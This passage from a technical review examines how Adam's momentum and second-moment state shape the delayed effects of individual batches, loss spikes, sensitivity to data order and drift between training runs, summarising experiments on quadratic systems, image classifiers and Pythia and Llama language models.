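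If $\beta_2$ is very low, $v$ can return to normal before the outlier has faded from $m$, leaving momentum without a large divisor to offset it. *Adaptive Optimization via Momentum on Variance-Normalized Gradients* (2026) shows that larger outliers then have larger effects, so Adam no longer limits their influence as it normally does. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, this can happen if $\beta_2$ is below 0.81.

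### Measuring the delayed effect

Liu and Li tested the joint map with paired runs that differed in only one gradient. The control run used the average gradient of a few reference batches, and the other run used the gradient of the batch under test. They then tracked the difference in loss between the two runs on a fixed test set.

The simplest systems had 512 weights and quadratic losses that changed gradually from batch to batch. After 40 steps of training, Liu and Li tested 16 batches in each of 32 systems and followed each pair of runs for 32 steps. To separate the effects of the weights, $m$ and $v$, they also ran versions in which the two runs initially differed in only one of them. The effect on the loss peaked near step 6 for the weights, step 16 for $m$ and step 26 for $v$. On the standard test loss, the peak effect from $m$ alone was almost five times that from the weights alone.

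Longer runs of 128 steps confirmed this order, but the timing for $v$ may differ late in training. After 40 steps, a new batch makes up about 2.5% of the bias-corrected second moment, compared with 0.1% once the correction has faded.

Liu and Li then checked whether the map could rank batches by the largest change in loss that each would cause. They compared its predictions with a strong alternative, which was to carry out the first step exactly and measure its effect. The table gives the median rank correlations, including those for two small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and for the Pythia language models:

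| System | Steps followed | Joint map | Exact first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, standard test loss | 32 | 0.835 | 0.774 |
| Convolutional network | 12 | 0.888 | 0.545 |
| Fully connected network | 12 | 0.762 | 0.566 |
| Pythia | 8 | 0.762 | 0.762 |

The map was clearly better for the image classifiers, where most of the effect came through $m$. When Liu and Li raised $\beta_1$ from 0.5 to 0.99 but kept the first movement of the weights the same, the total effect over 12 steps grew about fourteenfold in the convolutional network and twelvefold in the other. At its largest, the effect was an increase in loss in 57 of 96 cases and a decrease in the other 39.

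In the quadratic systems, the effect on the loss after one step already predicted later effects well. Liu and Li therefore constructed gradients whose effects after one step were identical in size. The largest later effects were typically about six times the first one, and the map ranked them almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.993. These gradients are artificial, because most of each one is a component chosen to have no immediate effect on the loss. They show that the first step can miss important differences between batches, but the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training.

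An independent study of smaller models, *Delayed Optimizer-State Transport Shapes Short-Horizon Training Decisions*, found that delayed effects can matter for a practical decision. It compared two methods of choosing when, within a window of eight steps, to give more weight to mathematics or to code in training Transformers with about 300,000 parameters. One method followed the effects through Adam's moments to the end of the window, and the other considered only the current step. They chose different schedules in 60 of 96 windows. The first method gave a lower loss in 10 of 12 training runs, but the average improvement was only about 0.0005.

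### Results for language models

The Pythia experiments used models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters and three kinds of text: Wikipedia articles, web pages and computer code. Each of the nine combinations began with 500 further AdamW updates, so that the moments weren't empty. Liu and Li then tested eight batches per combination. Calculating the full map would be impractical at this size, so they estimated its predictions by making very small changes to the gradient and observing how the models' outputs changed.

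The predictions were accurate for small changes. When Liu and Li scaled the difference between the two gradients down to a quarter, the typical error over the eight steps was about 9% of the effect. At full scale, the typical error was 39%, and only 56% of cases met their standard for a valid approximation. The predicted direction of the largest effect was still right in 65 of 72 cases.

Accuracy didn't decline with model size:

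| Parameters | Error for changes up to a quarter of full scale | Rank correlation at full scale |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.109 | 0.714 |
| 1 billion | 0.052 | 0.833 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.057 | 0.762 |

Overall, the map ranked batches no better than the exact first step did. It did better in five of the nine combinations, including all three with code, and worse in the other four, including all three with web pages. With only eight batches per combination and one random seed, these differences may be due to chance.

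In a further test on Wikipedia text, Liu and Li transferred a batch's effect on $m$ to the control run, but not its effect on $v$. The largest change in loss was about 50 for the smallest model, 9 for the middle one and 26 for the largest. When they transferred both effects, it was about 0.01 for every model. The large changes probably occurred because some weights had a very small $v$, so a large momentum without the matching increase in $v$ produced enormous steps. Ordinary training wouldn't reach such a state, since a batch always changes both moments, but the result suggests that estimating a batch's effect from $m$ alone could be badly wrong.

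### What if the later batches were different?

The joint map needs the later batches, which a developer may not know when the batch under test arrives. Liu and Li therefore asked how much of the delayed effect depends on those later batches. They kept the starting state and the tested batch fixed, drew 32 different sequences of later batches, and compared two sources of variation in the size of the effect:

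$$\Pi = \frac{\text{variance between tested batches}}{\text{variance between tested batches} + \text{variance between later sequences}}$$

The first variance compares each tested batch's average effect over the 32 sequences. If the later data determined everything, $\Pi$ would be close to 0, and if they made no difference, it would be 1. Liu and Li used the constructed gradients with equal first-step effects, so any remaining differences had to come from later steps. They also tried to rank the batches without any later data, by calculating the map once from the current state and applying it repeatedly:

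| System | $\Pi$ | Rank correlation of the repeated current map |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.730 | −0.066 |
| Fully connected network | 0.921 | 0.941 |
| Convolutional network | 0.700 | 0.755 |

In all three systems, more of the variation came from the tested batch than from the later data. A batch that had a large effect with one sequence therefore usually had a large effect with the others.

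The repeated map predicted the effect well for the image classifiers, but for the quadratic systems it ranked the batches no better than chance. Liu and Li suggest that the current dynamics in these systems were a poor guide to the later ones. The quadratic runs also lasted 32 steps instead of 12, which gave a mismatch more time to build up.

Liu and Li didn't repeat this test with Pythia, so neither result covers the language models. Their experiments also end after 8 to 32 steps, except for the 128-step runs on quadratic systems. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, about 97% of a batch's contribution to $v$ remains after 32 steps, and 88% after 128, so the experiments don't measure most of its later influence.

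### When the second moment causes a loss spike

During training, the loss sometimes rises sharply and then falls again, which researchers call a loss spike. The batch just before the spike is an obvious possible cause. *COPUS* (2026) reports that the developers of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model, dealt with about 20 spikes by returning to a checkpoint roughly 100 steps earlier and skipping the batches that seemed to trigger them.

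Spikes can also occur without an unusual batch. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, produced them with the loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$, which has one weight, constant curvature and no random batches. As the weight approaches the minimum, its gradients shrink, and $v$ slowly shrinks too. Adam's effective learning rate, $\eta/\sqrt{\hat v}$, therefore rises until it passes the stability limit described earlier (38 here), and the steps overshoot the minimum by more and more.

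The growing gradients should raise $v$ and shorten the steps, but at first they are too small compared with what $v$ already contains. In one run with $\beta_2 = 0.99$, the effective learning rate passed the limit at step 782, but $\sqrt v$ kept falling by about 0.5% per step until step 845. Once the gradients were large enough, $v$ rose quickly and the loss recovered. With $\beta_1 = 0.6$ and $\beta_2 = 0.5$, $v$ followed the gradients closely, and the loss oscillated only slightly.

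Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in a Transformer with about 10 million parameters. Before each of its seven spikes, $v$ in some layers fell by almost exactly 0.1% per step, as it would if new gradients were adding almost nothing to it. The curvature along the gradient, after Adam's scaling, stayed above the stability limit for several steps at every spike and at no other time. In a language model with 187 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, lowering $\beta_2$ from 0.999 reduced the number of spikes.

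These results don't rule out other causes. Bai and colleagues give proofs only for the one-weight problem, and they expect the shape of the loss and the lag in $v$ to act together in large models. Still, if skipping a batch avoids a spike, that doesn't establish that the batch was faulty, because the same batch might have been harmless if it had arrived when $v$ was larger.

The condition that makes the loss unstable during a spike also makes a small difference between two runs grow. Without momentum, a scaled curvature 10% above the limit multiplies the difference by −1.2 at each step, which makes it 38 times as large after 20 steps. Two runs that were almost identical before a spike could therefore be much further apart after it.

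Lowering $\beta_2$ may not prevent spikes in every model. Tang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, trained six small networks with many combinations of betas and found that spikes occurred when $1-\beta_2$ was small compared with $1-\beta_1$. For a Transformer that learned division modulo 53 (arithmetic in which counting returns to 0 after 52), their fitted boundary implies that spikes occur when $\beta_2$ is above about 0.73, if $\beta_1$ is 0.9. Lowering $\beta_2$ from 0.999 to 0.95 would therefore leave this model in the range where spikes occur. Within that range, the time between spikes tended to be longer when $\beta_2$ was closer to 1, so a partial reduction could make spikes more frequent.

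The same experiments suggest that the one-weight problem is too simple to predict where the boundary lies. In that problem, $1-\beta_2$ at the boundary is roughly proportional to the cube of $1-\beta_1$, but in the six networks the relationship was close to linear. Tang, Chen and Liu attribute the difference to the loss around a confident prediction, which is flat very close to the minimum and much steeper slightly further away. A normal Adam step can be long enough to reach the steep part.

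Other remedies act on the moments or replace Adam in part of the network. *SPAM* (2025) describes a version of Adam that reduces gradients whose squares are far larger than $v$ and regularly resets both moments to zero. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) examines the output layer of language models, where the weights for rare tokens have a small $v$ and so receive larger updates than under SGD. In one run of a model with 1.4 billion parameters, using momentum SGD for that layer and AdamW for the rest gave a lower final training loss than using AdamW throughout.

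## Does the order of the same data matter more under Adam?

Reordering is the mildest of the three changes to the training data because the model still sees every example. Halving a small learning rate cuts the effect of swapping two batches to a quarter under plain SGD, but only to a half under Adam over a short stretch of training. Order matters more under Adam in that sense, but momentum alone is enough to cause this, and much of the extra effect is temporary.

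### Two batches under SGD

Write $g_A$ and $g_B$ for the gradients of two batches at the starting weights $\theta$, and $H_A$ and $H_B$ for their Hessians. If SGD trains on A first, the weights have already moved by $-\eta g_A$ when B arrives, so B's gradient is now about $g_B - \eta H_B g_A$. The two orders lead to

$$\theta_{AB} \approx \theta - \eta g_A - \eta g_B + \eta^2 H_B g_A$$

$$\theta_{BA} \approx \theta - \eta g_A - \eta g_B + \eta^2 H_A g_B$$

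and the terms proportional to $\eta$ cancel in the difference:

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2\,(H_B g_A - H_A g_B)$$

If the gradients were constant, both Hessians would be zero and the order wouldn't matter at all.

For example, let a single weight start at 0, with a loss of $\tfrac12\theta^2$ on A and $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ on B. At a learning rate of 0.1, A leaves the weight at 0 and B then moves it to 0.1. In the other order, B moves it to 0.1 and A pulls it back to 0.09. The final weights differ by 0.01, and halving the learning rate reduces the difference to 0.0025.

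The formula works fairly well for single SGD steps on real language models. In *Commutator Memory*, Sweeney (2026) trained four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on two kinds of text, taking one step on each, in both orders. Given the two resulting models, the formula correctly identified which order had produced each one in 66 of 72 cases. The formula works poorly for AdamW. In an earlier test that Sweeney cites, it predicted the better order only 57% of the time after 20 steps, compared with 50% for guessing.

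Even under SGD, the difference caused by order can fade quickly along its original direction. Sweeney trained both versions of a 4-billion-parameter model for further SGD steps on the same batches from a third source. The median share of the difference remaining along that direction was 27% after four steps, 14% after eight and 7% after 16. The two models may have been further apart than these figures suggest, because the difference could also have grown in other directions.

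### Adding momentum

Now suppose that A always has the gradient $a$ and B always has the gradient $b$, so that curvature plays no part. Let Adam's first moment start at zero, and leave out the bias correction and the second moment. If A comes first, the first step uses $(1-\beta_1)a$ and the second uses $\beta_1(1-\beta_1)a + (1-\beta_1)b$. The first batch contributes to both steps but the second batch to only one, so

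$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} = -\eta\,\beta_1(1-\beta_1)(a-b)$$

With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the first batch has a total weight of 0.19 and the second 0.10. The difference is now proportional to $\eta$ instead of $\eta^2$.

The first batch doesn't keep this advantage, because more of the second batch's gradient is still in $m$ and continues to move the weights. After $n$ further steps on shared batches, the size of the difference is

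$$\eta\,\beta_1^{\,n+1}(1-\beta_1)\,|a-b|$$

The temporary difference in the first moment halves about every 6.6 steps, and after 50 steps it is about 200 times smaller. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis suggest measuring the effects of optimiser state over one or two half-lives, which here means 7 to 13 steps. Between a half and a quarter of the difference still remains at that point, so a longer experiment is needed to find out which effects last.

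### What lasts to the end of training?

In a long run at a constant learning rate, momentum gives almost every gradient a total weight of 1, except the last few dozen, which haven't finished moving the parameters when training stops. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the final gradient has a weight of 0.10, and all but the last 43 have a weight of at least 0.99. The total missing weight equals that of nine full gradients, however long the run. In a run of 10,000 steps, this is 0.09% of the total.

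Reordering earlier batches still has an indirect effect. As long as the two sets of weights differ by an amount proportional to $\eta$, their gradients on shared batches differ slightly too. The resulting steps differ by an amount proportional to $\eta^2$, so the lasting effect of momentum is second order, as it is under SGD.

Lowering the learning rate to zero removes most of the first-order effect at the end of training. If the rate falls linearly from a peak of $\eta$ over $T$ steps, swapping two neighbouring batches changes the weights by at most $\eta|a-b|/T$ through momentum and the schedule together. With 10,000 steps, the effect of swapping the last two batches is thousands of times smaller than at a constant rate.

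The learning rate schedule also makes order matter, even under plain SGD, because a batch moves the weights further when the learning rate is high. With linear decay to zero, the first half of training accounts for three quarters of the summed learning rates. A developer who puts all the mathematics in the first half and all the code in the second therefore gives the mathematics about three times as much weight. Random shuffling largely avoids this imbalance by spreading both kinds of text across the schedule.

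Adam's bias correction gives the earliest gradients more weight. If $\sqrt{\hat v}$ and the learning rate stay fixed, the first gradient eventually gets a total weight of about 3.0 and the second about 2.2. By step 30, a new gradient's total weight is within about 2% of 1. Momentum doesn't later cancel the effect of swapping these early batches, but warmup makes the effect much smaller by keeping the learning rate low during the first steps.

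The second moment can produce a lasting first-order effect at any point in training. Suppose a batch's squared gradient for some weight is twice the running average $v$. At $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the batch raises $v$ by 0.1% and shortens the next step by about 0.05%. At $\beta_2 = 0.95$, it shortens that step by about 2.4%. Another batch therefore moves the weight less if it arrives after the large gradient than if it arrives before, and no later step makes up the difference.

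Ordinary gradients therefore cause only small order effects through $v$, but outliers can cause large ones. At $\beta_2 = 0.999$, if a weight receives a gradient 100 times the usual size, an ordinary batch just after that outlier moves the weight less than a third as far as it would have long before it. Lowering the learning rate later doesn't undo this.

### A theorem for short stretches of training

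Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, proves a general version of the momentum result. The theorem fixes the number of steps, $K$, and lets the learning rate shrink. The weights then hardly move and the gradients stay almost constant, but each batch still changes $m$ and $v$ as much as before. For two orders $w$ and $w'$ of the same batches,

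$$\theta_K(w) - \theta_K(w') = \eta\,\Lambda + O(\eta^2)$$

where $O(\eta^2)$ stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as $\eta^2$. To find $\Lambda$, one runs the optimiser through both orders with every gradient held at its starting value. Under SGD at a constant learning rate, $\Lambda$ is always zero. With momentum or Adam, it usually isn't. The theorem covers both of Adam's moments, the bias correction and weight decay, provided that $v$ stays away from zero.

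Sweeney tested the theorem on Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, two language models with about a billion parameters each. The tests used LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each comparison used two 16-step runs. One trained on eight batches of one kind of text followed by eight of another, and the other reversed the two blocks. The experiments covered three pairs of text types, three seeds and five learning rates.

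From the difference in weights, Sweeney estimated the difference in evaluation loss, and then fitted the power of the learning rate with which it grew:

| Optimiser | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 2.005 | 1.960 |
| AdamW | 0.910 | 0.915 |
| Momentum with rescaled memory | 1.973 | 1.968 |

Doubling the learning rate therefore multiplied the effect of order by about 1.9 under AdamW and about 4 under SGD. Results were similar when Sweeney replayed random orders on Pythia-1B from a single saved state: the standard deviation across orders grew as the learning rate to the power of about 0.92 under AdamW and 2.00 under SGD.

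A separate test on Pythia-1B shows that this doesn't require per-parameter step sizes. Momentum SGD with a fixed coefficient had a power of 0.998, compared with 1.988 for plain SGD. The difference therefore depends on whether the optimiser keeps a memory of past gradients, and developers who use SGD usually add momentum.

The control in the last row lengthens the optimiser's memory as the learning rate falls, using $\beta = e^{-c\eta}$ with a constant $c$. This restored a power close to 2, which supports the explanation that the first-order effect comes from a memory that lasts a fixed number of steps. It isn't a practical way to make order harmless, because order makes little difference here partly when the batches have had little of their effect yet. At a learning rate of 0.00005, $\beta$ is about 0.9974, so by the end of the 16 steps the first batch has had only about 4% of its eventual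 effect and the last batch about 0.3%.

The fitted powers also don't show which optimiser is more sensitive at the learning rates developers would choose. At the same learning rate, the variance across orders was between 640,000 and 390 million times as large under AdamW as under the control. Sweeney attributes most of this ratio to AdamW's gradient scaling, which the control lacks, rather than to AdamW's memory.

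As the blocks get longer, the second-order effect of curvature can become larger than the first-order effect, depending on the model and the learning rate. Sweeney's formula for AdamW with a fixed divisor gives the first block an advantage equal to the weight of 2.9 gradients over 16 steps and 9.0 over 256. This advantage cannot exceed 9 because it comes from gradients that are still in $m$. The largest coefficient of the second-order term grows from 11.5 to about 15,000 over the same range.

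Sweeney also derives how these effects could add up over many windows. With independent reshuffling, their typical sum grows with the square root of the number of windows, but if the same order repeats, it can grow linearly. Momentum's contribution should mostly cancel, since each window applies the gradients the previous one left in $m$, but the effects of $v$ and of curvature can still accumulate.

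### A large share of the gradient

In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) reports a much larger figure, attributing about 85% of the gradient to ordering. The experiments used AdamW to train a two-layer Transformer on addition modulo 9,973.

At selected epochs, LeDoux averaged the gradients from all the batches, then went back to the weights at the start of the epoch and ran three more epochs in new random orders. LeDoux attributed the part of the original average that lay along the mean direction of those three epochs to the content of the data, and the rest to its order. The share attributed to order was between 83% and 89% for all four ways of ordering the data, including ordinary reshuffling.

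LeDoux sometimes describes this as a share of each step's gradient, but the measurement is of the average over an epoch, with one seed for each kind of order. Reshuffling also changes which examples are batched together, so the share includes the effect of batch composition.

A large ordering share in every epoch may make little difference by the end of training. With reshuffling, LeDoux found that the ordering part was about 2.8 times as long as the content part, but pointed in a new direction each epoch. Suppose the content part always has length 1 and the same direction, while the ordering parts are independent. After 100 epochs, the content parts add up to a length of 100 and the ordering parts to about 28, because the total length of independent parts grows only with the square root of their number. After 5,000 epochs, the totals are 5,000 and about 198. Real content gradients also change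 direction, so the proportions would differ.

Sweeney likewise argues that the two papers' results are compatible. LeDoux measures how much an epoch's average gradient depends on the order of the data, whereas Sweeney measures how far apart models end up after training on the same batches in two different orders.

Repeating the same order every epoch can prevent the ordering parts from cancelling. When LeDoux trained on 0.3% of the possible number pairs, a model trained in one fixed random order reached 99.5% test accuracy by epoch 659, while a model trained with reshuffling had 0.30% accuracy after 5,000 epochs. All six seeds with a fixed order generalised within 700 epochs, but LeDoux tried only one seed with reshuffling.

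This large difference in accuracy probably depends on the task. LeDoux argues that almost any fixed order of the pairs contains periodic patterns that help with modular addition. The advantage was much smaller for addition modulo 97 with 26.5% of the pairs, where every model generalised. A fixed random order reduced the average number of epochs from 253 to 230 with a weight decay of 0.1, and from 1,776 to 1,206 with a weight decay of 0.01.

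None of these runs compares AdamW with SGD. LeDoux reports that AdamW's steps were on average 58 to 246 times as long as the learning rate times the gradient, and argues that this amplifies the effect of order. But a developer who switched to SGD would usually raise the learning rate to compensate for SGD's shorter steps.

### How large is the effect on loss?

For ordinary fine-tuning with reshuffled data, the effect on average loss appears to be small. Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B for 512 AdamW steps on two mixtures of mathematics and code, one with equal parts and the other with a 70/30 split. Each mixture had 25 runs that differed only in the order of the data. The last column gives the share of all 625 pairings in which the comparison between two single runs had the opposite sign to the average difference:

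| Learning rate | Average difference in loss between mixtures | Standard deviation from order | Pairings with the opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.00159 | 0.00111 | 16.5% |
| 0.0001 | 0.00083 | 0.00168 | 33.0% |
| 0.0002 | −0.00127 | 0.00422 | 43.7% |

Even the largest standard deviation, 0.00422, corresponds to a change of about 0.4% in the typical probability of the correct token, for example from 0.500 to 0.498. This hardly matters to someone who wants a generally capable model, but it matters a great deal when comparing two similar datasets, because the worse dataset can easily appear better if each is run only once.

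Sweeney gives a formula for the number of runs needed on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$ at the usual 5% significance level, when order causes a standard deviation of $\sigma$:

$$n \ge 15.7\,\left(\frac{\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

At the middle learning rate, this is about 65 runs for each mixture.

The standard deviation grew almost fourfold as the learning rate rose fourfold, which is what a first-order effect would produce. This is weak evidence, since the experiment used only three learning rates and the models also learned different amounts over the 512 steps. It also had no matching SGD runs, so it doesn't show how much of the variation came from AdamW's memory.

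## How far apart do two training runs drift after a small change?

Two training runs that differ only by a slight change to a single weight can produce models with clearly different weights that answer many questions differently, even though their average loss is almost the same. Image classifiers are most sensitive to such changes at the very start of training, under both SGD and Adam, while one small language model was very sensitive in mid-training and hardly at all near the end. In some experiments that altered the weights or the order of the data, runs drifted further apart with Adam than with SGD. There seems to be no published comparison of the two optimisers when examples are removed.

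### Copying a network in mid-training

The usual experiment goes back to *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). Researchers train a network for a while, copy it, and train the two copies with different random choices, such as the order of the data. The copies receive different batches at every step, so the final distance between them is the combined result of many small differences.

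In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network to a chosen step, copied it, added a little noise to the weights of one copy, and then trained both on identical batches. They confirmed that without the noise, the two copies remained exactly equal.

The simplest way to compare the finished networks is the distance between their weights. A second measure is the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises on the straight line between the two sets of weights, $\theta$ and $\theta'$:

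$$B = \max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta'\big) - \alpha L(\theta) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta')\Big]$$

A model with a single weight $\theta$ and loss $(\theta^2-1)^2$ has minima at −1 and 1. If one run ends at −1 and the other at 1, both have a loss of 0, but the point halfway between them has a loss of 1, so the barrier is 1. If the runs end at 0.9 and 1.1, the loss falls between them and the barrier is 0. A barrier close to zero means both networks lie in the same low region of the loss, or basin.

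Two networks can behave identically and still have a high barrier between them, because swapping two hidden units can create a barrier without changing any output. Kwok and colleagues therefore reordered one network's hidden units to match the other's as closely as they could. This didn't lower the barriers, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions, although a better matching method might have lowered them.

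### The first few hundred steps

In their main experiments, Kwok and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with SGD for 25,000 steps. Noise added at the start of training produced large barriers even when it was only 0.01% of the size of the initial weights. Changing a single weight by a similarly small proportion also produced large barriers, even though this change was smaller than the rounding differences ordinary hardware introduces.

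The sensitivity fell quickly. The same noise had much less effect when added after 125 steps, 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only noise as large as 10% of the initial weights still produced a barrier. A falling learning rate can't explain the early drop, because the learning rate was still rising during its 500-step warmup.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, found a similar early phase using SGD with momentum and even smaller noise, of size $10^{-7}$. With VGG-16, the noise led to a substantial barrier only if they added it within about the first 2,500 steps. With ResNet-20, the cutoff was between steps 100 and 500. Both groups saw this phase with SGD, so it isn't unique to adaptive optimisers.

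Developers can make the early phase of training less sensitive, but Kwok and colleagues didn't manage to remove the sensitivity. Making the warmup ten times as long lowered the barriers, and so did using a wider network with fewer layers. With both changes together, noise at the very start of training still produced barriers.

If the curvature of the loss were constant, any growth in the difference between two runs would be exponential, as in the earlier example with one weight. In Kwok and colleagues' experiments, neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially over the course of training, and they don't know what determines the rate of growth. A developer therefore can't use how quickly two runs separate over a few steps to extrapolate how far apart they will be at the end of training.

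### Adam and SGD

Kwok and colleagues also trained ResNet-20 using AdamW without weight decay, which is equivalent to plain Adam. Noise produced higher barriers and larger distances than with SGD. The networks reached the same test accuracy (89%) and training loss (0.13) with both optimisers, so the comparison is reasonably fair in this respect. But they tested only one learning rate for Adam, 0.003, and a lower rate might have given a different result.

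The reason for the difference is also uncertain. Kwok and colleagues speculate that Adam and weight decay both reduce stability by leading to sharper regions of the loss, but they didn't test this. They write in the main text that weight decay reduces stability, but in an appendix that it slightly increases it. The two parts are also inconsistent about whether larger batches help, though both report that networks trained with Adam were less stable.

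Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, compared the optimisers in more detail by training pairs of networks from the same initial weights on differently ordered data. Their simplest networks were linear, with several layers but no nonlinear step between them, so that even the deepest one can only compute what a single layer could. The table gives the barriers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. These barriers measure the rise in test error, in percentage points, instead of the rise in loss:

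| Layers | SGD, rate 0.1 | SGD, rate 0.01 | Adam, rate 0.005 | Adam, rate 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 47.74 | 0.07 |
| 8 | unstable | 0.06 | 68.22 | 73.78 |

The result for the four-layer network depends heavily on the learning rate. At Adam's higher rate, a network halfway between the two solutions could get about half the digits wrong, although both end points are more than 90% accurate. At the lower rate, this barrier almost disappears. The eight-layer network is better evidence against Adam because its barrier stays very high at both rates.

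Altıntaş and colleagues attribute the difference to Adam's adaptivity. Their SGD runs also used momentum, so momentum alone can't explain Adam's high barriers. Warmup can prevent some of the effect. In a network with one hidden layer and a nonlinear step, Adam's barrier at the higher rate was 2.86 points without warmup and 0.23 with it. SGD's barrier was 0.05 without warmup.

A large enough difference in the second moment can also separate two runs by itself. In *Revisiting the Initial Steps in Adaptive Gradient Descent Optimization* (2024), networks with identical initial weights ended in different basins when one run started $v$ at zero, as usual, and the other started it at random positive values. This is a much larger change to $v$ than a single example would normally cause.

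These experiments make it likely that Adam can amplify small differences more than SGD does, particularly at high learning rates and without warmup. They don't support a general ranking, because nobody in these studies tuned each optimiser's learning rate before comparing the drift.

### Starting from a pre-trained model

Fine-tuning usually begins from weights that are well past the early sensitive phase, so it should be more stable. Kwok and colleagues found that it was for ResNet-50 networks pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning started from a late checkpoint, noise of up to 1% of the initial weights left the barrier at zero when rounded to two decimal places.

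The weights still drifted apart. With 0.001% noise added near the start of fine-tuning, the final distance was 39.4. With a thousand times as much noise, it was 40.4. There was no measurable barrier between the networks in either case, so distance alone is weak evidence of whether two networks ended in the same basin. It is also weak evidence of the size of the original change.

For language models, longer pre-training sometimes made fine-tuning less stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 steps. On two of the five tasks, the checkpoint with the most pre-training gave the highest barriers. They saw a similar trend when they fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on mathematical word problems.

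They suggest that long pre-training fits a model so closely to its original data that later changes disrupt it more. This is a guess, and each fine-tuning result averages only two runs. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a heavily trained model will be robust during fine-tuning.

### Two checkpoints of a small language model

Kwok and colleagues measured drift mainly through barriers. Liu and colleagues, who studied language models in pre-training, also checked how many outputs changed. They trained a model with 76.8 million parameters for 5,000 AdamW steps and perturbed it at ten checkpoints. Each time, they altered only the weights, only $m$ or only $v$, shifting it in a random direction by $10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-4}$ of its size. They then continued the original and altered runs on the same batches.

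Altering the weights by $10^{-5}$ of their size at step 2,000 led to large differences after 200 more steps. The altered and unaltered models ranked a different token first at 35.7% of positions and gave different answers to 16.2% of benchmark questions. When each model continued a set of prompts by always choosing its top-ranked token, only 0.8% of the continuations were identical.

At step 4,000, the model hardly reacted. The table compares the two checkpoints after 1,000 further steps:

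| | Altered at step 2,000 | Altered at step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between weights, relative to their size | 0.39–0.40 | below 0.015 |
| Positions with a different first choice | about 27% | 1–1.5% |
| Benchmark answers unchanged | 87% | 99% |
| Generated texts identical | 0% | 75% |

The difference in held-out loss was at most 0.06 in either case.

Liu and colleagues found that two runs drifted apart by similar amounts whichever part of the training state they altered. They measured drift as the length of the difference between the two runs' next updates, divided by the length of the original run's update. With a perturbation of $10^{-5}$, the average drift over all ten checkpoints was 0.505 when they altered the weights, 0.507 for $m$ and 0.529 for $v$. Comparing only the weights is therefore not enough to tell whether two runs will stay close.

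At the sensitive checkpoint, this measure was 0.960 when Liu and colleagues altered the weights. If the two updates are equally long, that value means they are about 57° apart. Unrelated updates would be about 90° apart and give a value of about 1.41, so they overstate the difference when they describe the two runs as taking nearly independent steps.

Two further training seeds also had a sensitive and a stable checkpoint, but at different steps. At each seed's most sensitive checkpoint, the typical drift was about 0.96 for two of the three seeds and 0.24 for the third.

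### Why answers change when the loss doesn't

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and ranks the token with the highest score first. Let $\mu$ be the gap between the two highest scores. If no score changes by more than $\delta$, the first choice is certain to stay the same as long as

$$\delta < \frac{\mu}{2}$$

because the leader can fall by at most $\delta$ while the runner-up rises by at most $\delta$. With a gap of 4, every score could change by 1.9 without affecting the first choice. With a gap of 0.02, a change of just over 0.01 in each of the two scores can reverse them.

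Such near-ties are probably very common in Liu and colleagues' small model. Its final validation loss was 3.92, which means that it typically gave the correct token a probability of only about 2%. Some of the changes in the model's top-ranked token will have replaced one wrong token with another.

The average loss can stay the same even when many scores change by more than this. To first order, a change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights changes the loss by $\nabla L\cdot\Delta\theta$, where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the average loss. This product is close to zero if $\Delta\theta$ is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. Predictions then improve at some positions and get worse at others, and the effects cancel in the average.

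PIQA, for example, is a set of questions about everyday physical tasks. After the small change at step 2,000, the two models disagreed on 28 of 200 PIQA questions, yet both had an accuracy of 56.0%. Each question has only two possible answers, so exactly one model was right whenever they disagreed. Since their accuracies were equal, each was right on 14 of the 28. An accuracy of 56% is close to guessing, so the models probably scored the two answers almost equally on many questions.

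Generated text magnifies the disagreement, because each token depends on the ones before it. If each token has an independent 1.3% chance of changing, a 64-token text has about a 43% chance ($0.987^{64}$) of staying identical. With a 35.7% chance per token, it would almost never stay identical.

### What made the checkpoint sensitive?

Liu and colleagues proposed a score to identify sensitive checkpoints in advance. It estimates how strongly one AdamW step responds to a tiny change in the weights, accounting for the effects on the next update and on the divisor $\sqrt{\hat v}$. Across the ten checkpoints, the score had a correlation of 0.640 with the final difference between updates, compared with 0.984 for the learning rate alone and 0.979 for the size of the update.

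The learning rate differed considerably between the two checkpoints in the table. If cosine decay began right after warmup, the rate was about 3.7 times as high at step 2,000 as at step 4,000. The checkpoints also differed in training progress and in Adam's moment estimates. The comparison shows that sensitivity can change greatly during a run, but not how much of the change comes from Adam's state.

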